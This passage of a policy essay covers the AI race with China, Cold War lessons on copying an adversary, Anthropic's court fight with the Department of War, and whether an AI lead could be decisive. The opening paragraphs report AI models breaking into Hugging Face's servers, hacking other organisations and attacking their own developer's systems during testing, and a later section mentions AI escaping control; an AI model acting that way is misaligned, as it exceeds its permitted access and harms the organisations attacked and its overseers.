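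Chinese AI companies publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31, or 3.6 per cent, nine of which had results available by launch. China Economic Review (2026), which reported the count, adds that companies may have run private tests. American companies publish more, but their models also misbehave. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, one of its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Anthropic found three cases in which its models had hacked other organisations.

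Chinese practice is changing. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe how a national association for AI safety emerged, which they consider a turning point for Chinese policy on frontier models. Ma (2026) reports in the state-run *Global Times* that in December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax said its new M4 model had found ways to attack the company's own systems. The company left some abilities out of the public version and planned to offer them to a few approved Chinese research institutions, much as Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners.

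Skipping safety tests may save a company some time, but it has not put Chinese companies in the lead. A chip shortage has held them back, so comparing them with their rivals cannot show how much time they saved. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that any lead gained by dropping safeguards would be brief. Weak security is also a military risk, because an army that relied on agents as easy to hijack as those CAISI tested in 2025 would give its enemies a way to turn its systems against it.

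## Must democracies adopt the same methods to keep up?

Few Americans openly propose copying the Chinese police state, but many argue that the United States can't accept limits on AI that China ignores. American governments faced a similar argument during the Cold War, and they secretly copied some Soviet methods while rejecting others.

### The case for matching an adversary

In July 1954 President Eisenhower asked James Doolittle, the general who had led the first American air raid on Tokyo, to review the CIA's covert operations. Doolittle's panel reported in secret that September. It believed that the Soviet Union wanted to dominate the world by any means, and wrote that "there are no rules in such a game". It said Americans would have to reconsider their ideas of fair play and learn to subvert and sabotage their enemies with cleverer methods than those used against them. The panel called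 this a "fundamentally repugnant philosophy" that the public might one day have to accept.

The panel argued that if a democracy refuses to fight dirty because of its values, and a dictatorship then defeats it, it loses those values too. An enemy that knows which methods a democracy has ruled out can also plan around them.

The history of the hydrogen bomb supports this view. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government not to develop the weapon, and most of them thought restraint might set an example. Soviet scientists were already working on their own hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

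Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, makes the modern version of the argument. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Karp and Nicholas Zamiska argue that software will increasingly decide wars and that Silicon Valley's engineers, who have preferred to build shopping and advertising apps, have a duty to help defend their country. In 2023, Karp wrote that America's adversaries would not stop for "theatrical debates" about military AI. Governments provided more than half of Palantir's revenue in 2024, so Karp profits when they accept his argument. His financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and Sakharov had no such interest.

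### What would a democracy copy?

People who want to match China may be thinking of watching and influencing citizens at home, building weapons that choose their own targets, or freeing AI companies from regulation. Each would affect the competition differently.

Domestic surveillance has the weakest connection to foreign rivalry. It might help to catch spies and terrorists, but monitoring millions of ordinary Americans would not stop a Chinese missile or improve an American chip. It can even help the rival, because a larger surveillance system would give foreign hackers more to steal. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. Domestic propaganda has a similar defect, since it makes the public easier to lead but no better informed about the rival.

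The case for autonomous weapons is much stronger. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. A drone that can steer itself over the last few hundred metres may still hit its target, while one that needs a pilot will probably miss. An army that gave up such weapons could lose battles to one that kept them, as Robert Work feared when he was deputy defence secretary.

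Deregulation is supposed to save time, so whether it helps depends on how much delay safety rules cause and how long any lead would last.

### Kennan's warning and the Church Committee

On 22 February 1946 George Kennan, then a diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington a long telegram about Soviet behaviour. He ended by warning that the greatest danger was that Americans would "become like those with whom we are coping". He thought the health of American society would strongly affect the outcome of the contest, because communism gained strength from the failures of other systems.

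Kennan did not always follow his own advice. In 1948 he proposed a secret programme of political warfare against the Soviet Union, including propaganda and support for resistance groups. The CIA office that ran it grew from 302 employees in 1949 to 2,812 in 1952. Kennan had expected a small operation for occasional use, and he later called the initiative the greatest mistake he ever made.

Congress did not investigate the results thoroughly until 1975, when the Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church. The committee found evidence of at least eight CIA plots to kill Fidel Castro between 1960 and 1965. The agency had also sent poison to the Congo to kill Patrice Lumumba, the country's first prime minister, but others killed him before the CIA could. None of the plots that American officials initiated succeeded. The senators concluded that "means are as important as ends" and that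 the United States must not adopt the enemy's tactics.

The committee also found large-scale spying at home. The CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters over 20 years, and the FBI's headquarters held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The FBI began a programme called COINTELPRO in 1956 to disrupt the American Communist Party. It later targeted civil rights groups, opponents of the Vietnam War and the Ku Klux Klan, among others. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself.

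William Sullivan, a senior FBI official, told the committee that agents had used these techniques against Soviet spies and then used them at home. "We did not differentiate," he said. His testimony is the best evidence for Kennan's warning, because it describes how methods adopted against a foreign enemy came to be used against citizens.

Much of the spying also failed to achieve its own aims. The committee counted more than 500,000 FBI investigations of supposed subversives between 1960 and 1974, but prosecutors had not charged anyone since 1957 under the laws against planning or advocating the overthrow of the government.

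Suspicion of communists also helped China directly. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the American government accused him of communist ties, which it never proved, and took away his security clearance. After five years of restrictions it sent him to China, where he led the missile programme.

### The garrison state

In *The Garrison State* (1941), the political scientist Harold Lasswell had described a more complete version of Kennan's fear, a possible future in which "specialists on violence" would be the most powerful group in society. Air power had put civilians in as much danger as soldiers, so a government that constantly expected war would have a reason to organise everyone's life around war. Its rulers would direct industry, use propaganda to keep up morale, force people to work and suppress opposition. Lasswell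 thought this could happen in democracies too, though he presented it as a tendency that people could resist.

The United States did not become a garrison state, and *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), by the political scientist Aaron Friedberg, credits Americans' resistance to state power. Congress refused Truman's proposal to give all young men military training. Taxpayers and their representatives limited military budgets, and businesses fought off central planning. The government closed many of its own arsenals and shipyards and bought weapons from private companies. Eisenhower worried that unlimited defence spending would lead to a garrison state.

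Friedberg argues that this resistance helped America win the Cold War. Military spending fell from about 14 per cent of national output in 1953 to about 5 per cent in the late 1970s, which left money and talent for the rest of the economy. The burden was light enough for the public to bear for four decades. The Soviet government faced no such resistance and eventually took more for its armed forces than its economy could spare.

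Friedberg, who worked for Vice President Dick Cheney and has long called for a harder policy towards China, argues that limits on the state are a source of strength in a long rivalry. By his argument, people who want to win that rivalry have a reason to value those limits, as civil libertarians do.

### What the Cold War record can and cannot show

The Cold War shows that a democracy can win without copying all its rival's methods. In 1969 Richard Nixon ended the American programme for offensive biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 but secretly expanded its own programme, and in 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States lost nothing important by giving up these weapons, but it could do so safely because it still had a nuclear arsenal that could deter a biological attack.

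It is harder to show that restraint caused the victory. The United States began with a much larger economy and richer allies, so it might have won even with a more intrusive government. Its government was not small, either. In the mid-1960s it paid for about two-thirds of all American research and development, including much of the early work on computers. Friedberg's evidence supports limiting what the government can command, but it doesn't support keeping the government out of technology.

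Some of the copied methods may also have worked. Defenders of covert action point to Italy in 1948, where the CIA secretly funded parties that defeated the communists, although those parties might have won anyway. The Church Committee studied abuses, so its findings are a poor guide to how often secret operations succeeded.

Time is another difference. The benefits of resisting state power emerged over 40 years, as the Soviet economy slowed. A competition that ended within three or four years would be too short for such benefits to appear, though it would also give a government less time to build a garrison state. However, the cost of surveillance limited how many people the FBI could watch, and AI weakens that protection in a democracy just as it does in a dictatorship.

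### Amodei's limits

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei tries to accept both Doolittle's premise and Kennan's warning. He supports giving democracies the AI they need to defeat autocracies because he sees no other way to stop a powerful dictatorship. He thinks defending against AI-guided drones and cyberattacks would require AI about as good as the attacker's. But he argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

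Amodei treats using AI for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda as always wrong, and he doesn't think existing American law is enough to prevent it. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, but it would probably allow the government to record every conversation in public places. Nobody could have listened to that many recordings before, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. Amodei therefore favours new legislation and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

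His other two limits are conditional. Fully autonomous weapons and AI that advises on strategy could help defend a democracy, so he would allow them with strict safeguards. He worries most about having too few "fingers on the button", since a handful of officials might control an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that legislators or judges might need to help oversee such weapons.

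The rule is clearest where copying China would bring the least military benefit. Giving up domestic surveillance would do little to weaken a democracy in a war, so the absolute limits should be easy to keep. Competition mainly pushes democracies to build autonomous weapons, for which the rule gives only general guidance. Safeguards would have to be in place before the weapons were built, but a government that thinks it is behind has a strong reason to build the weapons first.

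Amodei also wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which is close to what Doolittle recommended. He expects firm limits at home to stop such methods from spreading there, but Sullivan's testimony shows how easily they spread in the 1950s and 1960s. Amodei heads Anthropic, which sells AI to the American government, so he has a commercial interest in the case for arming democracies. He admits that AI companies are a danger too and should face close scrutiny.

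### Does racing itself make democracies more nationalist?

Other critics object to the race more than to any particular method. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that race rhetoric could do damage even if nobody was racing. It encourages fear of foreigners, makes cooperation look disloyal and discourages public debate about how to use the technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, extends the argument to superintelligence. If the winner would gain overwhelming power, they write, a country that expects to lose has a reason to attack before the race ends. The few people running the winning project would also have overwhelming power over their own country, whatever its constitution.

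The naval race before 1914 illustrates the first problem. The German Navy League, which campaigned for a bigger fleet, had about a million members. In Britain, crowds and newspapers demanded eight new battleships with the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait." Governments that had encouraged such feelings to win funding for ships later found it harder to compromise.

In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic spying that led to charges against university researchers. Several of the cases collapsed, and the department ended the programme in 2022. A 2023 study by Yu Xie and colleagues found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 per cent after the initiative began. Like the treatment of Qian Xuesen, the initiative sent skilled people to the country it was meant to hold back.

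However, AI is probably not a major cause of American hostility to China. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of the country rose from 47 per cent in 2018 to 83 per cent in 2023, during disputes over trade, Covid and Hong Kong. It then fell to 77 per cent in 2025, as talk of an AI race increased. The critics' argument is stronger as a warning about what governments do than as an explanation of public opinion.

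### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the American government punished Anthropic, an AI company, for refusing to drop two limits on military use. The facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) are mostly undisputed. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms let them analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

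In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

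On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed in early March. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February orders, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave the military without AI.

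#### The government's reasons

The government's most general reason was democratic control. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, which he thought should belong to the president and the American people. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the same point in a statement in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, writing that the military needed full access to any model in its sensitive systems. Existing law would still apply. The Washington Examiner commentary *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race* accused the company of campaigning against "Pentagon policies that didn't exist".

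Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, gave more specific reasons in a four-page memorandum and later statements:

- Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.
- A model might get worse as Anthropic added new data, or contain hidden biases or ways in.
- Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits.
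- An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which made Michael doubt that the software would keep working.
- The company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press while the two sides were still negotiating.

Government lawyers added that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. They were also concerned about guardrails that Anthropic might not have disclosed, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

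Some of these concerns are reasonable. A commander needs to know that software will not refuse a lawful order in the middle of a battle, and nobody can fully predict how a language model will behave. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights. But voters have little control over surveillance they don't know about, as the Church Committee found. "Lawful" is also a weak limit where the law is out of date. American agencies have bought location and browsing data from commercial brokers without warrants. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic in court, warned about using AI on data that the military and other agencies collect. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban them, and the department can change its own policy.

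#### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. The courts reached opposite results within a month.

| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person might manipulate a product so as to stop it working |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
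| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. Anthropic could not reach, change or switch off a model once the military had installed it. Before the ban, Anthropic had also told the department that it did not object to the operation its executive had asked about.

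Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted its fears. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a threat. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. Lin agreed that the department could choose any supplier, but did not accept that it could punish one for its views.

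The Washington court had refused in April to suspend the ban while it considered the case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI "during an active military conflict". The United States was then at war with Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

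Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas, both Trump appointees, ruled for the government in September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) details their reasoning. They held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't use old versions for ever. They found that the department excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Katsas also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

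Judge Karen Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing. She thought Congress had written the law to address deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforced its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security.

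The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. Lin's ruling cancelled the other designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

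Neither court decided whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that backed Anthropic in court, argues that Congress should settle those questions. A new law would address Hegseth's objection to company executives making military policy and Amodei's objection to relying on old laws.

The dispute also tests Friedberg's argument. A government that can ruin a supplier for refusing a contract term has moved some way towards the Chinese system, in which companies have little power to refuse the army. But unlike a Chinese company, Anthropic could sue, publish its side and win in one court.

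### Giving up rules to win

The Trump administration punished Anthropic while removing rules for AI companies in general. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, points out that this was contradictory, because officials cited the race with China to justify deregulation and then imposed some of the harshest sanctions in the industry on an American company.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that each month of faster development is worth more to national security than the safety that regulation would provide. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". That May, the House of Representatives voted to block state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99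 votes to one.

Abiri argues that the policy fails even if national security is all that matters, because three assumptions behind it are wrong. The first is that a lead will last. He objects that any lead would be brief, which is persuasive for methods and models that others can copy but less persuasive for compute.

Abiri disputes another assumption, that regulation slows innovation, arguing that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. Abiri credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. Research has generally found that environmental rules have small effects on competitiveness and somewhat encourage cleaner technology. But the comparison gives only limited reassurance about AI, because car makers had years to adapt to each new standard, while an AI company may release several models in a year.

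The last assumption is that developing AI faster makes a country safer. Abiri expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then to help small groups build biological weapons, and finally to leave people with AI they can't control. The danger from biological weapons is especially difficult for supporters of deregulation because a terrorist could use an unsafe American model against Americans, and being ahead of China would not prevent it.

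Supporters reasonably reply that rules slow only those who obey them. If Washington requires months of testing and Beijing does not, only American companies are delayed, and the world still faces the danger from Chinese models. The strength of this argument depends on the rule. Suppose American companies lead by seven months and must give outside testers one month with each model before release. If the companies work on the next model in the meantime, every model comes out a month late, and the lead falls to six months and stays there. A rule that slowed the research itself by 10 per cent would be more serious, because the lead would keep shrinking and disappear in just under six years. That assumes Chinese companies would maintain their pace with less American progress to learn from.

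Many proposals are closer to the testing rule. In June 2026 Amodei called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for dangers including cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Proposals to slow development would shrink the American lead more, unless China slowed down too. Rules that require companies to protect their models from theft could even lengthen the lead, since a rival that can't steal a model has to spend time and compute building its own.

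Nuclear power offers examples for both sides. Soviet reactors like those at Chernobyl lacked the strong containment buildings that American regulators required, and officials kept earlier accidents secret from the people who operated them. The 1986 explosion cost the Soviet Union enormous sums and destroyed much of its citizens' trust, and Mikhail Gorbachev later called it perhaps the real cause of the country's collapse. When a reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, its containment building kept in most of the radiation. But American regulation became slower and more expensive afterwards, and power companies ordered no new reactors for about 30 years. Orders were already falling before the accident, so regulation was only part of the reason.

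## Could a lead in AI give one state decisive power over the others?

The case for giving up safety rules is strongest if the winner of the AI competition gains lasting power over everyone else. Political leaders have often claimed that the winner would. On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." He added that he wouldn't want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia, which has not become one of the leaders in AI, would share what it learned.

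In Ireland on 13 September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Donald Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Nine days later he told the United Nations that "whoever wins Superintelligence wins" (Innocent, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*, 2026). Leaders of more than 20 countries had just asked for binding safety measures, but Trump rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" (The New Indian Express, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026).

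### The argument for a decisive advantage

Neither president explained how a lead in AI would turn into power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had offered an explanation in *Superintelligence* (2014), which popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". In Bostrom's account, AI improves at a rate equal to the effort behind it divided by the difficulty of further progress. People supply the effort at first, but once AI supplies most of it, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next, so progress accelerates unless the difficulty rises just as fast.

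Bostrom noted that in past technological races the runner-up usually trailed the leader by a few months to a few years. If AI took decades to go from human level to superintelligence, several projects would probably reach it at about the same time. If it took days or weeks, the leader could finish before anyone else had started.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. He imagined the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers compressing ten years of algorithmic progress into one year or less. He compared the military result to the Gulf War of 1991, when American-led forces with much newer technology defeated the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground campaign.

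Their argument has five steps:

1. AI takes over much of AI research and speeds it up.
2. The leader's small advantage therefore grows.
3. The leader turns better AI into overwhelming economic or military strength.
4. Its rivals cannot catch up or protect themselves in time.
5. The leader keeps control of its own AI.

The argument as a whole is less likely to hold than any one of its steps. If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the chance of all five holding would be about 33 per cent. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney puts the chance of a decisive advantage above 50 per cent, but only for a country that has already developed superintelligence on its own.

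The hardest part of turning a lead in AI into decisive power may be keeping control of a superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that an American AI that escaped control would be no better for China than American domination.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

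METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models faster than before, as measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The central estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

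*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to take part of the conclusion on trust, although METR accepted no payment from Anthropic.

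Anthropic has also reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not mean eight times as much progress. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone had at least doubled what each Anthropic researcher could do, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree. Progress also speeds up less than researchers' productivity does, because they still have to wait for computing power to test their ideas.

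Doubling the pace of progress is a big change but not yet an explosion. An explosion depends on how much each generation of AI shortens the work on the next. Suppose one generation takes 12 months. If each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the total time stays under 24 months, however many generations there are. If each takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the limit is ten years. METR compared only two periods, so its result cannot show which of these paths AI is on.

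According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks. The acceleration that forms the first step of the argument has therefore begun, but nobody outside the companies can tell how far it will go.

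### Would a small lead grow?

Faster research increases a lead only if the follower doesn't speed up as well. Suppose the leader starts seven months ahead, the average American lead since 2023, and then works at twice the old pace for a year.

| Follower's pace during the year | Gap after a year, in months of progress at the old pace | Time the follower needs to cover that gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19 | 19 months |
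| 1.5 times the old pace | 13 | About 9 months |
| 2 times the old pace | 7 | 3.5 months |

If the leader and the follower both double their pace, the follower ends up fewer months behind. But each month of delay would then matter more, because AI would improve more in a month.

Chinese companies have kept up partly by copying methods and training on the outputs of American models. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think espionage would make any lead short-lived. But a company can make copying harder by keeping its best models to itself, since a rival can't train on the outputs of a model it can't use. Companies already do this to some extent. According to Mowshowitz, the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when one includes the models it uses internally.

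Spies could still steal those models, but automated researchers would also need huge numbers of chips for their experiments, and China has far fewer than the United States. The American advantage in chips is therefore the best reason to expect a lead to grow. Export controls on chips would also matter more if AI takes over AI research.

### Can superintelligence defeat nuclear weapons?

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, which weakens Aschenbrenner's comparison. Modern War Institute quotes another report that likens a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. That comparison is also weak, because superior weapons did not win the war by themselves. Hernán Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population.

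A better test is whether AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale defines a decisive advantage as the ability to disable every other country's nuclear arsenal without suffering unacceptable damage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, James Fearon explains why he doubts that even superintelligence could do this.

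Until 1945, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Nuclear weapons removed that requirement, so a small country can now deter a much larger one. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States, yet the United States can neither safely invade it nor make it give up its bombs. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker country may bid higher because it cares more about the outcome, and economic growth from AI would not change this.

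To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons almost simultaneously, without having tested the whole operation. If a rival had 200 launchers and the attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the attacker would have an 87 per cent chance of missing at least one. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance for each launcher, it would have an 18 per cent chance of missing at least one.

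A nearly successful strike on a nuclear arsenal could still be disastrous. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two policy researchers argue that most leaders would not risk a strike that left 5 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal intact. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, so 5 per cent would be about 30.

A cyberattack might disable many weapons at once, so the chances would no longer be independent. Fearon recommends disconnecting nuclear command systems from outside networks more thoroughly. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disrupt those systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

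A near-perfect missile defence would also be hard to build, since a rival could add decoys or deliver its bombs by another route. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because of American missile defences. If AI made it possible to track submarines at sea, Russia could move its missile submarines to Lake Baikal, where enemy submarines cannot follow. And if a commander moved launchers according to private coin tosses, even a superintelligence could not predict where they would go.

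Fearon allows some exceptions. An AI that could control people's minds on a large scale would overcome these defences, though he considers such an AI fanciful. More realistically, the first country with much better targeting could win a limited war over territory. His example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that began by disabling American forces in the region. Winter-Levy also told Rodriguez that nuclear deterrence does not end coercion. A lead in AI could therefore be very valuable without letting a state conquer a nuclear power.

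### How long do rivals have?

Countermeasures take time, and a very fast advance in AI might not leave enough. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that automated military research could put one country years or even decades ahead before its rivals had adapted. As a comparison, it imagines the United States having reliable intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers. Both governments would then have been tempted to strike first.

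Even after a weapon is designed, someone has to build factories, test the weapon and train people or machines to use it. The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to develop the F-35 fighter in October 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in July 2015. Governments can move faster when they are frightened. The US Navy began its Polaris missile programme in 1956 and sent the first submarine armed with the missiles on patrol in 1960. AI might greatly shorten design work, but it can do less to shorten the time needed to pour concrete or gather enough steel for a fleet.

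These delays would slow both the leader's new weapons and its rivals' countermeasures. But Russia and China already have submarines and mobile missiles, so they would be improving an existing deterrent. Cyber weapons are the main exception to these delays because they need no new factories. Fearon accepts that a lopsided cyber advantage could greatly help an attacker in the short term.

Fear of losing a deterrent could be dangerous even if a disarming strike remained impossible. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government with this fear might fire too quickly in a crisis. Katzke and Futerman fear that it might also sabotage or attack the leading AI project before it was finished. They call the race a "trust dilemma", in which each country would prefer mutual restraint but races because it doubts that the other will hold back.

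### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949, which makes those four years the closest Cold War test of whether a technological lead can give one state decisive power over the others. It also had the world's largest economy and had suffered far less war damage than the Soviet Union.

The nuclear stockpile was surprisingly small.

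| Year | American nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

In the early years, American atomic bombs were mostly sets of parts, and a team of about 39 people needed two days to assemble one. In 1948 the air force had only about 30 aircraft able to drop them. The numbers were so secret that Truman was shocked to learn in April 1947 how few bombs there were.

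James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make Moscow more cooperative in Eastern Europe. In September 1945 he went to London to press for more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, jokingly asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. The conference ended without agreement, and Byrnes complained that the Russians "don't scare". By early 1948, communists controlled Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. Moscow also rejected an American plan for international control of nuclear energy.

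In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. Truman sent Britain 60 B-29s, the type of plane that had bombed Hiroshima, although none of these could carry an atomic bomb. The blockade continued for another ten months, and the United States and Britain defeated it by flying in food and coal. The bomb did not get the roads reopened, though it may have helped discourage Soviet forces from shooting at the supply planes.

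Some Americans wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union while only the United States had atomic bombs. Their government rejected the idea partly because it doubted that it could win such a war easily. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and thought the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe.

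Moral objections mattered too. In July 1948 Truman told advisers that the bomb was used to kill women and children and was not an ordinary military weapon. In 1950 NSC-68, the policy paper that called for a huge military build-up, rejected a surprise attack as ineffective and "repugnant" to many Americans. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also stress ethical and political restraint to explain why the United States did not try to conquer the world. But the small stockpile and the Soviet army also stood in the way, so it is hard to say how strong that restraint would have been if victory had looked easy.

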